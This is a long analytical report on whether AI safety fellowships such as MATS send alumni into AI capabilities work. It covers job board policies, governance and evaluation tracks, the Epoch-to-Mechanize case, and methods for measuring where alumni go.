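Several respondents thought a junior job could be worthwhile for the skills. One argued that the skills a person gains early in their career probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. Another pointed out that about 6,000 authors had papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. However, a tiny share of a very large effect can still matter.

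A third respondent would approve of taking a capabilities job to learn only if the person kept reading about AI risk and kept friends who worried about it. This respondent feared that people would come to share their colleagues' views without hearing a convincing argument for them. The respondent favored taking a job to influence the company only if the role was very senior.

The time lost from safety work matters more to this argument than the direct harm of capabilities work. For an engineer who could start safety work now but spends two years in capabilities first, the table shows how much more productive those two years must make their later safety work to break even. It assumes a break-even ratio of 10, meaning each year of capabilities work cancels a tenth of a year of safety work, and that anyone who doesn't move to safety work stays in capabilities.

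| Working years remaining | Certain to return to safety | 70% likely to return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 times as productive | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |

With five years remaining, the two years in capabilities take away two years of safety work and do harm equivalent to losing only another 0.2 years. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the organization's job board manager called it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world dramatically, would arrive within five years. On that view, working in capabilities first is a poor choice for people who can already get safety jobs, though it is easier to defend for those who can't.

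Three of the 11 respondents were much more hostile to capabilities work. One objected that it leaves less time for the slowest safety research. Another thought that a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by speeding up safety research and by not speeding up capabilities. The third objected most to publishing advances and attracting new companies, and advised people to find employers that keep their research private.

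Other respondents found the label "capabilities" too broad. One separated work on likely bottlenecks, such as making large models more efficient to train, from ordinary machine learning research that has little effect on when powerful AI arrives. They told students not to worry about their projects. This suggests that training programs should focus more on which team a graduate will join and what that team is trying to improve than on whether the employer is an AI company.

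Some critics oppose taking even safety jobs at labs. They argue that methods for controlling models make products easier to sell, and that visible safety teams help companies reassure politicians and recruit idealistic engineers. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a confidentiality agreement may prevent a researcher who makes an important discovery at a lab from taking it elsewhere. Defenders reply that capabilities researchers may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch with worried colleagues, and that employees can report reckless behavior that outsiders would never see.

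There is evidence for both views. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. The team reportedly never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team after several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. But 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy for managing the risks of more powerful models influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. A safety team's value therefore depends heavily on its resources and on whether leaders act on its findings. A program that recommends lab safety jobs should try to check both.

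80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument, sometimes made by people on either side, that an individual's choice hardly matters because the company would hire someone else. An offer is evidence that the company expects the person to do better work than the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. In a safety job, too, a graduate contributes only the difference between their work and that of the person the lab would otherwise have hired, which is small if that person is nearly as good.

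### Which lab jobs the 80,000 Hours board lists

The staff of the 80,000 Hours job board have had to turn these arguments into a rule, because they list some lab jobs and leave out others. In 2023 a critic complained privately that the board included jobs with no obvious connection to safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineering at Anthropic. The staff removed one engineering job. After the critic complained publicly in early 2024, they removed the prompt engineering job too, but defended the general practice because they thought even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best next step for some readers.

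In response to the departures from OpenAI's superalignment team, 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, dropping jobs that were only loosely related to safety. It also revised its 2023 career guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which had described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as seeming "reasonably inclined towards safety." Arden Koehler, announcing the new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024), explained that events since the 2023 version had made the organization more concerned about work at these companies.

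Some critics thought this was not enough. In *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (2024), Raemon argued that the board should drop every OpenAI job. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan for keeping their judgment in a company that had misled its own staff, and a public job board can't screen applicants for either.

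Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that it recommends jobs, not organizations. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, preventing theft of its models would make the world safer. He also named evidence that would make him stop listing a safety team, such as a year or so without relevant published research or a new goal with less emphasis on safety. Raemon answered that 80,000 Hours was still trusting the job descriptions of a company that had broken public promises. After reading one advertisement for an alignment researcher, Raemon guessed there was a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job.

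Another critic asked who would benefit from seeing OpenAI's safety jobs on the board. Anyone qualified would already know about OpenAI, while a hesitant reader might take the listing as approval. This objection is hard to answer for safety research but weaker for information security, where a good candidate may never have thought of working at an AI company. 80,000 Hours kept the jobs and reworded the warnings beside them. One participant complained that it also still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

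The board's general policy in June 2026 had no special rule for OpenAI or any other company. 80,000 Hours lists a job if it could help solve a major problem directly or give someone the skills, connections or credentials to do so later. Listing a job does not mean 80,000 Hours approves of the employer. It thinks people should almost never take a job that directly causes a lot of harm, even for the sake of a greater good, but it may list a harmless or useful job at a harmful organization. Barnes has also ruled out listing a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage than someone else would.

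This policy leaves much to the judgment of staff. They normally spend less than a minute on each job at an organization they know, so they must rely largely on the employer's description of the work, which was Raemon's complaint. Listing jobs for the skills they offer also makes the board harder to interpret. In an informal Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% of respondents had not known that the board included such jobs and thought this was important.

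Which AI jobs the board lists now matters more to its users. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it considered work on advanced AI much more urgent. Before the change, about 88% of the board's users already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI.

### Pledges and repayment

Advice and job listings leave the decision to the graduate. A program could instead ask participants to pledge to avoid capabilities work, or require them to repay their stipend if they took it up. Return-of-service scholarships for rural doctors have a similar repayment rule. A government or medical school pays for a student's training, and the student agrees to work for some years in an area that lacks doctors or repay the money.

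Repayment would be a weak deterrent in AI safety because the stipends are small compared with lab salaries. A MATS fellow on the winter 2027 rate receives $19,200 over 12 weeks. That is about three weeks' pay before tax for a junior engineer, based on Kidd's estimate of $350,000 a year. A medical scholarship covers years of expensive training, so a doctor who leaves early may owe far more. A program could set a penalty much larger than the stipend, but the financial risk might put off applicants who fully intend to work on safety.

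The obligation would also be harder to define than a doctor's obligation to work in a particular town, which is easy to check. A safety program would have to decide whether a researcher who uses reinforcement learning to make a model more honest is also making it more useful, and it might need confidential information to find out. A ban on working at labs would be simpler to enforce, but it would rule out the safety and security jobs that many people in the field recommend.

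A pledge without a penalty would depend on the motives that programs already struggle to assess at admission. It might still help someone who wants a reason to refuse a tempting offer. But it would do little to stop people who come to believe that capabilities work at a responsible lab is good for safety, because they could take such a job and feel they were keeping the spirit of their promise.

Paying people to stay in safety avoids some of these problems. One participant in the 2026 discussion of field-building suggested insurance for people who try to start field-building projects. Anyone who failed and could not find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $300,000, though the participant expected most people to find work within a few months. A similar guarantee for researchers could make them less likely to take a capabilities job for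 financial reasons. It would help only if there were eventually safety jobs for them. Barnes noted in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or background an organization needs, and that organizations that want to hire may not have enough managers to supervise new staff.

### When people change teams

Graduates who choose risk-reducing jobs may end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for these jobs to try out for other roles during hiring, and it warns that an employer may also change someone's duties or guide them toward a different position after they start. One of the anonymous experts thought that people in general research jobs could often shift their work toward safety, but warned that others would keep getting promoted in capabilities and never make the move.

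Employers have more power than training programs to hold on to people. Labs often structure pay to reward staff for staying several years, and someone used to a high income may find it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company.

Programs can help graduates prepare for this before they start a lab job. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He agreed in advance on what he could publish without the company's approval, and decided that losing the freedom to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to quit. A program could ask each fellow who accepts a lab job to write down similar conditions, including which changes of team would make them leave, and share them with a friend outside the company.

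## The move toward governance and evaluation roles

A program can also change what it trains people to do. Some programs have added places in policy research and technical governance, which is technical work that makes rules for AI enforceable. Whether or not they intended to, these programs have become less likely to supply teams that train large models, because such teams have little use for someone who has spent three months studying export controls. The programs also prepare people for evaluation roles, which involve testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behavior.

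### How large the change is

MATS used to sort its research by topic, such as interpretability, evaluations or governance. For summer 2026 it switched to five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that the new tracks group people by how they work. Policy and strategy fellows turn research into proposals that officials can act on. Technical governance covers evaluation standards and compliance checks, and compute infrastructure covers chip tracking and physical security.

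Three of the five tracks concern governance or its enforcement, but together they have less than three-fifths of the places. In January 2026, Kidd estimated that the current program was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% research on agency, 10% governance and 9% security. Governance's share had stayed within a few percentage points of 10% for two years.

MATS has also counted summer 2026 offers by the tracks that applicants ticked. Applicants could tick more than one, so the rows overlap.

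| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share receiving an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Between 20 and 43 of the 126 people with offers (16% to 34%) had ticked at least one of the last three tracks. Some of them probably joined a technical project, so the share doing governance research may be lower.

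MATS has since reorganized again, adding a biosecurity track alongside the one for founders and field-builders. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including a single policy and governance track with 12 of the program's roughly 62 streams. Streams differ in size, so governance's share of fellows may differ from its share of streams. In winter 2024–25, governance had a smaller share of fellows than of mentors, according to MATS.

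Evaluation work has grown more clearly, though the track names don't show it because evaluations belong to the empirical track. In winter 2023–24, 18% of MATS fellows' research was in evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and 44% was in interpretability. Kidd's figures for early 2026 were 27% for evaluations and 26% for interpretability. The comparison is rough, since Kidd didn't say whether the later figures counted fellows or mentors. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers 34 empirical streams from summer 2026, 11 of which tested for dangerous capabilities.

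Policy programs have grown too. GovAI had a record number of fellows in 2025. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director Talent* reports that applications across its programs more than tripled in a year, with well over 1,000 for the latest fellowship round. The number of places has grown far more slowly. Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni in mid-2025. A year later it had more than 100, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026).

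Horizon has added a part-time program that gives mentoring and career grants of up to $100,000. It served 45 people in its second cohort and aims for 100 to 150 a year, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Talos Network, which trains people for European AI policy, has at least 62 alumni. One fellow listed in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had just finished a GovAI fellowship, so adding up the places at each program would count some people twice.

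Counts of the whole field also suggest a shift, but its size depends on the counting method. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical staff, including those in policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. On these estimates, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%.

The same analysis gives fitted growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Working backward from 2025 at those rates gives about 339 technical and 228 non-technical staff in 2022, a non-technical share of 40%. That would mean most of the apparent shift comes from the newer count including more organizations. But the fitted rates probably understate growth, because they are calculated as if each organization had had its current number of staff since it began. The true share in 2022 was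 probably between 25% and 40%. All these figures are rough, since the author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

### Why the places grew

Programs' public explanations for this move don't mention capabilities spillover. When MATS announced in 2024 that it would add governance mentors, it argued that governance could help reduce existential risk and that the field needed more mentoring. MATS's *Policy and Governance* adds that many of the hardest problems are no longer purely technical, and that decisions in the next 6 to 12 months will shape what labs build and what governments require. GovAI wants to relieve a shortage of expertise, especially in government. Horizon's job notices describe rapid growth and strong interest from applicants, but don't mention keeping people out of capabilities work.

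This silence is weak evidence by itself, because a program has little reason to advertise that its other tracks might do harm. The pattern of growth is more informative. MATS expanded evaluations faster than governance, and it would probably have done the opposite if it had mainly wanted to distance its fellows from the labs.

Akash, who works in AI policy outside MATS, made an argument close to the spillover one. Akash noted that fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 careers survey were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash asked whether training people for the labs was the most useful thing MATS could do, and suggested following the ERA fellowship, where two-thirds of fellows would work on governance or technical governance. The main objection was that labs could already attract and pay talented people much more easily than governments could. Kidd replied that MATS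 wanted more governance mentors but had trouble finding them. It had approached seven people in 2023, only one of whom was interested, and then 25 more, seven of whom were interested.

Technical mentors were much easier to find. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors across all subjects asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for only 80. MATS chose mentors largely on advisers' ratings. Kidd later said on The Cognitive Revolution that these advisers, who included governance researchers, had historically rated governance mentors relatively low. Kidd suspected that governance research was harder to do well because it was harder to see which actions would follow from it. MATS also saw less need to expand into governance because GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and the research organization RAND already ran programs.

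Government demand best explains the growth of those specialist programs. The UK and US governments both set up AI safety institutes. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also supplies mentors to MATS and has two named streams in the winter 2027 program. Policy fellowships can supply people whom government offices might not find on their own, and Horizon pairs its training with a placement. GovAI's alumni in 2025 went to the US Senate and the UK institute, but also to Google DeepMind.

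A shortage of technical jobs may have encouraged some people to try governance, but it doesn't explain much of the move. At the growth rates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field would add roughly 126 technical jobs and 150 non-technical jobs a year. MATS alone plans three cohorts of about 120 fellows a year, so competition for technical jobs is probably fierce. But competition for policy jobs may be just as fierce, and technical employers still wanted particular skills in 2024. The 31 interviews in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams, Jones and colleagues found strong demand for people who could design and run experiments.

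According to those interviews, technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff also most wanted people who could manage staff and projects. That demand helps explain MATS's founding and field-building track, which is open to generalists. It doesn't explain the policy places well, because a think tank researcher does a different job.

Funders have some influence over the mix of research areas. Grantmakers were among the 12 people who advised MATS on mentors for winter 2024–25, when MATS accepted relatively many evaluation applicants and relatively few interpretability applicants. Their individual ratings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether those ratings caused the difference. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues for funding training on the grounds that programs strongly influence people's careers, not that governance is a safer choice than technical research.

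### Why governance should cause less spillover

The skills that governance fellows practice are less useful for building models. MATS's rubric for governance applicants leaves out technical execution, and the program offers fellows on non-technical tracks up to $8,000 a month for computing, half the maximum for technical fellows. A person who has written memos about data center inspections may understand AI very well but be unable to improve how a lab trains a model.

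Most of the intended employers don't train frontier models. A fellow in a congressional office, for example, has no capabilities team to transfer to. The fellow could still apply to a lab later, but would probably need to learn new skills.

These barriers are weaker for people who arrive with technical experience. For example, one of IAPS's 2026 fellows had built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA facility. Some governance graduates also join labs, including GovAI alumni. They may well do policy work there, which causes little direct spillover unless it helps a company avoid useful rules.

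Governance research can also speed up AI through policy. In 2025 GovAI's work for US policymakers included research on the most effective ways to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Computing power strongly affects progress in capabilities, so one successful infrastructure proposal could speed up AI more than several graduates taking engineering jobs. This research fits GovAI's aims, since its director describes its task as helping decision-makers get the benefits of AI quickly as well as protecting the public.

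Even a large fall in the number of people leaving for capabilities work would be only a weak argument for governance places. Suppose 100 technical places produce 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers, while 100 governance places produce 80 people in safety and 2 in capabilities. At a break-even ratio of 10, where 10 capabilities researchers cancel out the good done by one safety researcher, the technical places do as much good as adding 79 safety researchers and the governance places as much as adding 79.8. Technical places are still better if the average governance graduate in safety does more than about 1% less good than the average technical graduate in safety. At a break-even ratio of 1, the governance graduate would have to do more than 10% less good.

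Nobody can measure a graduate's value to within 1%, so the choice between tracks should depend almost entirely on how useful the work is. MATS's advisers seem to have favored technical research on average. Akash thought governance was more neglected. Kidd also thinks the two depend on each other, because tests and demonstrations of dangerous behavior convince policymakers to act and give them something specific to regulate.

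### How evaluations can make models more capable

Evaluators need many of the same skills as capabilities researchers. In summer 2026, machine learning engineering skill mattered slightly more to MATS's dangerous-capability streams than to its interpretability or control streams. In a statistical model of which applicants mentors ranked, its coefficient was 0.31 for the dangerous-capability streams and 0.23 for each of the other two groups. The difference could easily be noise, but it gives no reason to think that evaluators need less engineering skill.

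Their tests can also become training material. A typical test of an AI agent consists of a task, a simulated computer, and a program that checks the result. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the same parts, so a test of whether a model can break into a network could also help train one to do so.

Evaluators can keep their tasks private, but this makes it harder for others to check the results. Privacy also doesn't help if a developer pays for the test. The research group Epoch AI used money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set. Many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, after the benchmark was public. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the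 problems, and admitted that it should have been more open. Even without training on them, a developer can use such problems to see which of its methods work best.

Evaluators also try to draw out a model's full ability, a practice called elicitation. If a model fails a test of whether it can help design a weapon, the evaluator needs to know that it couldn't have succeeded with better instructions. Evaluators may also give the model more tools, let it make more attempts, or train it further. A method that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task from 30% to 50% may also help it do ordinary work, which would make the method useful to product teams.

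Avoiding elicitation for this reason would be a mistake, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Evaluators can limit the spillover by reporting what a model achieved without publishing every method they used, although the developer may still need those details to reproduce the result.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, came from Epoch. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced the company in April 2025, with the stated aim of enabling the full automation of the economy. Epoch is the kind of nonprofit that training programs hope their graduates will join, though it doesn't run a training program itself or train frontier models.

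Critics objected that the founders were speeding up AI with knowledge and reputations they had gained at a group with safety funding. Some also asked whether Epoch's research had been helping to advance AI capabilities all along. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, respected the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labor would be a great loss for most people.

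Besiroglu replied that automation could create vast wealth and much higher living standards. The founders have also argued that full automation is coming whatever any one company does. This argument is hard to reconcile with their stated aim, because labs would have little reason to pay for environments that didn't help them automate work sooner. It is more convincing if rivals would have sold the labs equally good environments.

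The founders appear to have moved into capabilities work because they thought faster automation would be good, not for lack of other options. Working at a nonprofit does nothing to change that view. Their experience measuring what AI can do was also useful for a company that sells tasks for training it. An evaluation nonprofit may therefore be a safer employer than a lab on average but still occasionally produce a founder whose company has a large effect. One case can't show how often this happens.

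### Evaluators who work inside a lab

An evaluator's distance from a lab also depends on how they access its models. An outsider testing a finished model sees little of how the company trained it. Someone working inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, could also examine unreleased models and the company's safety procedures, and might find problems that an outsider would miss.

More work of this kind would raise the demand for evaluators, and training programs are well placed to supply them. For example, Apollo Research, whose business is testing AI models, runs two of MATS's winter 2027 streams, so some fellows will train there.

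But working inside a lab would remove much of the separation from labs that makes evaluation roles seem safer. Over several months, an evaluator could learn how the lab's unreleased models work, get to know its researchers and show them their skill, which would put the lab in a good position to recruit them. METR's high pay reduces the financial incentive to move, but METR can't match a lab's computing power or offer the same chance to work on the newest models.

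The prospect of a job could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticize the company. US law partly addresses this problem in banking by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. An evaluation organization could ask staff who work inside a lab to accept a similar restriction. The restriction could apply only to the lab they assessed, so that they could still take other safety jobs, and the organization could pay them something if they were out of work during that year.

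## Tracking where alumni go

Participants who move into capabilities work often do so after a program ends, so staff learn about it only if they keep track of alumni. From tracking, staff could learn how common these jobs are among alumni and perhaps which of the program's own decisions lead to them, though tracking doesn't stop anyone from taking such a job.

### Counts from surveys and public profiles

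In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programs. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 35 had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 21 did alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, but MATS listed them in its report. Of the three alumni who worked on capabilities, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another described their work as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was at a startup incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety.

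MATS originally reported 7% because it had counted the two late replies and two people who finished the program after the period the survey covered. Adding only the two late replies would make the figure 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers this misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also replied late but didn't work on capabilities.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (2025) covers more programs in less detail. Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, but could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, classified it using personal judgment, and estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab outside an explicit safety team. Clay admitted to "eyeballing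 it a bit" and had no formal definition of safety work.

The highest estimate comes from the March 2026 comment that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, as MATS says, about 10% work in capabilities. The comment refers to long-term career data but gives no table, dates or definitions. In 2024 MATS said it was looking up each alumnus's employer and would share the results separately. Kidd said two years later that MATS was working on an updated analysis, in a discussion of Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs.

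It is also unclear which alumni the 80% figure covers. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it applied the figure to all 446 of its alumni at the time. For autumn 2026, it applied the figure only to those who had graduated before 2025.

BlueDot followed up on a much less selective program, its 2022 alignment course, which offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all 342 online and sent them a survey. It found that 123 of them (36%, though BlueDot reported 37%) now worked on safety more or less full-time. It did not report how many of the other 219 worked on capabilities, though the same search could have provided at least a rough count.

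ARENA surveys participants on the last day of the course, when it is easy to reach everyone but too early to know where they will work. ARENA found that 4 of 29 participants in its January–February 2026 cohort were in hiring processes for safety jobs and 24 were applying or planned to apply. In the next cohort, 6 of 26 had confirmed full-time safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

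Some programs publish only a success rate. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a London research program, advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, while Talos gives 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. Neither had published a report explaining its figure. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. None of these figures shows how many of the remaining alumni work on capabilities.

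### Why 1.4%, 4.5% and 10% can all be honest

The estimates cover different people at different times. MATS's 2024 survey reached fewer than half of the people who had finished by summer 2023. The 2026 ratio probably includes later cohorts, and the earlier alumni had two more years to change jobs. If 4% of alumni worked on capabilities in 2024, and 3% of the rest moved into capabilities work each year and nobody moved back, the share would be almost 10% by 2026.

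Clay's figure combines programs that prepare people for very different jobs. MATS supplied 218 of the 647 profiles, and many of the others came from policy fellowships such as GovAI and Talos. Overall, 4.5% of the profiles, or about 30 people, were at frontier labs outside safety teams. If 22 of them had attended MATS, the share for MATS would be 10%. As a measure of capabilities work, Clay's category also leaves out people who advance capabilities at smaller companies, and it may include lab employees who work on policy or security.

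How independent researchers are counted also makes a large difference. The table shows the number of alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, based on replies to the 2024 survey.

| Counted as safety | One capabilities worker | All three known capabilities workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employed and independent researchers (56) | 56 | 19 |
| Employed researchers only (35) | 35 | 12 |

So the same survey can give a ratio of 56:1 or 12:1, and 12:1 is not far from the 8:1 that MATS reported in 2026. The 8:1 ratio refers to people "employed" in safety, which may exclude independent researchers. If the 80% of alumni in safety includes independent researchers, and they are still 29% of alumni, then only 51% are employed in safety, and the 8:1 ratio implies that about 6% work on capabilities rather than 10%.

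Safety teams at frontier labs are another source of disagreement. MATS said that alumni on these teams generally described their work as alignment or control, and that some also selected capabilities. Public profiles give less detail. One alumnus told MATS that they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff," on a team that deliberately builds misbehaving models to study them. A researcher who saw only the job title could not tell this person from someone who trains larger models.

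Founders are no easier to classify. The alumnus at the incubator selected "capabilities" despite working on startups intended to help safety. Someone else might have put that person under "safety", leaving only the two people who did pretraining under "capabilities".

Alumni who go on to another fellowship can also make a program look more successful. Clay found that 72 of the 647 fellows (11%) did another fellowship afterward. The rate was 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and 7% for MATS. A person in a second fellowship may count as still working in safety without having found a job. If they later find one, both programs can count that as a success.

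Overlapping categories can make a table of alumni jobs almost meaningless. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analyzed 106 replies. Its table shows the share of each cohort at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab." Across all cohorts, about 101 people (95%) were at a safety organization and 86 (81%) were at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people must be in both categories. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50% to "80%+."

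It is hard to believe that four-fifths of MATS alumni worked at frontier labs. The table puts all 18 people in the group labeled 8.1 at a frontier lab, although the summer 2025 program was still running or had only just ended when MATS did the survey. A mistake in how MATS grouped the answers seems more likely than a mass move to the labs. Even if the figures were correct, they would not show how many people worked on capabilities, because the table does not separate safety staff from other lab employees.

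A better record would list each person's employer, team and main duties separately, with the date. Readers who disagree about what counts as safety could then sort the jobs themselves. Thomas-Walters recommends that programs publish their definitions before looking at the data and have someone classify the jobs without knowing who attended the program. Two people could also classify the same sample of jobs independently, to measure how often they disagree.

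### What the missing replies could hide

About 85 of the 157 MATS alumni didn't reply and are missing from the 2024 statistics, which include one person who worked on capabilities. The share of all alumni who did so could therefore be anywhere from 0.6%, if none of the missing alumni worked on capabilities, to 55% (86 people), if all of them did.

Including the two late replies raises the minimum to 3 of 157, or 1.9%, but leaves the maximum at 55%, because the maximum already counts everyone missing as having worked on capabilities. The table shows the results under assumptions between these extremes.

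| Rate of capabilities work among people who didn't reply | Overall share, 1 case in 72 replies | Overall share, 3 cases in 74 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| The same as among those who replied | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Twice as high | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Four times as high | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% |

The maximum is absurd as an estimate, but four times the rate is possible. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to answer a survey about their AI safety career, and may not want to tell the program that they now train larger models. MATS warned that its 2025 survey overrepresented engaged and successful alumni. But busy safety researchers also ignore surveys, so the difference between respondents and nonrespondents may be small.

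Even if the 72 people had been a random sample of the 157 alumni, they could easily have included only one person working on capabilities by chance when the full group had four or five. If ten alumni (6.4%) worked on capabilities, a random sample of 72 would include at most one of them less than 2% of the time.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* allowed for missing replies when estimating the camp's benefits. Of the 24 people who answered its survey, 4 (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb preferred an estimate of 7.9%. A cautious program would assume that alumni who didn't reply did not benefit, and that many of them went on to do harm, such as by working on capabilities. A program that assumes they resemble those who replied will probably overestimate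 its benefits and underestimate its harms.

Looking up the missing alumni would narrow the range much more than repeating the survey. If MATS identified the jobs of 75 of the 85 and found five in capabilities, it would have six known cases and ten people still missing, so the true share would be between 3.8% and 10.2%. MATS said in 2024 that alumni's employers were usually public knowledge, so it should be able to look up most of them, although vague job titles would make some people hard to classify.

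### What alumni would have done otherwise

Even a complete count would not show how much capabilities work a program caused. Some alumni would have taken the same jobs anyway, and others might have gone into capabilities work if they hadn't attended.

BlueDot tried to estimate its effect by comparing what people planned in 2022 with what they did later. Of the 105 people who had moved into safety work, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to, and BlueDot credits the course with speeding up their careers. The other 20 had other career plans or none, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in safety without the course. This comparison is more informative than the rise from 18 people to 123, but other events could also have changed people's plans. ChatGPT came out during those two years, and many people who had never taken a course began to worry about AI.

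In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining the two answers hides how confident people were. Alumni may also give too much credit to a program that they enjoyed and that paid them.

Some individual answers bear more directly on spillover. One person said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that this was a good thing. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. The program may therefore have reduced the skills that person could bring to a capabilities team.

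The people working on capabilities were not asked in the survey what they would have done without MATS. The two who worked on pretraining at Anthropic might have joined a frontier lab anyway, or they might have met their future colleagues through the program. Their answers would be subjective, but there are only three known cases, so a short conversation with each person would have been easy.

### Following applicants on both sides of the cutoff

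Programs that reject most applicants could learn more by tracking some of the people they reject and comparing them with alumni. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 audited programs had published such a comparison, although they already had applicants' scores and contact details.

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an admissions cutoff. Applicants with almost the same score should be similar in ability and motivation, so a sudden difference in their later careers at the cutoff would probably come from the program. The main outcome would be whether applicants worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. To measure spillover, the study would also need to count capabilities jobs.

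For MATS's summer 2026 cohort, comparing applicants just above and just below the composite score required to reach the last stage would reveal very little about the program. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked the people with the lowest scores at that stage, so applicants on both sides of the cutoff had almost no chance of attending. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* adds that some people reached the last stage by one of three other routes without meeting the required score.

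A better comparison would be between people who received offers and people on the waiting list. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the waiting list. A researcher could match the lowest-ranked people with offers in each stream to the highest-ranked people on that stream's waiting list. Both groups would have impressed the same mentors and applied for similar projects. Mentors still preferred one group, so the two wouldn't be identical, but many of the people in them would probably be similar. Thomas-Walters argues that the order of applicants very close to a cutoff is little better than chance.

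Some people decline their offers, and some on the waiting list get in later. The study should keep everyone in their original group, because regrouping people by whether they attended would make the groups less alike. Suppose 90% of people with offers attended, 20% of those on the waiting list got in, and the offer group was 14 percentage points more likely to work in safety later. The estimated effect of attending would be 14 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 20 percentage points. People on the waiting list may also join another fellowship, so this would be the effect of MATS compared with their next-best option, not with no training.

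The main difficulty is sample size. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

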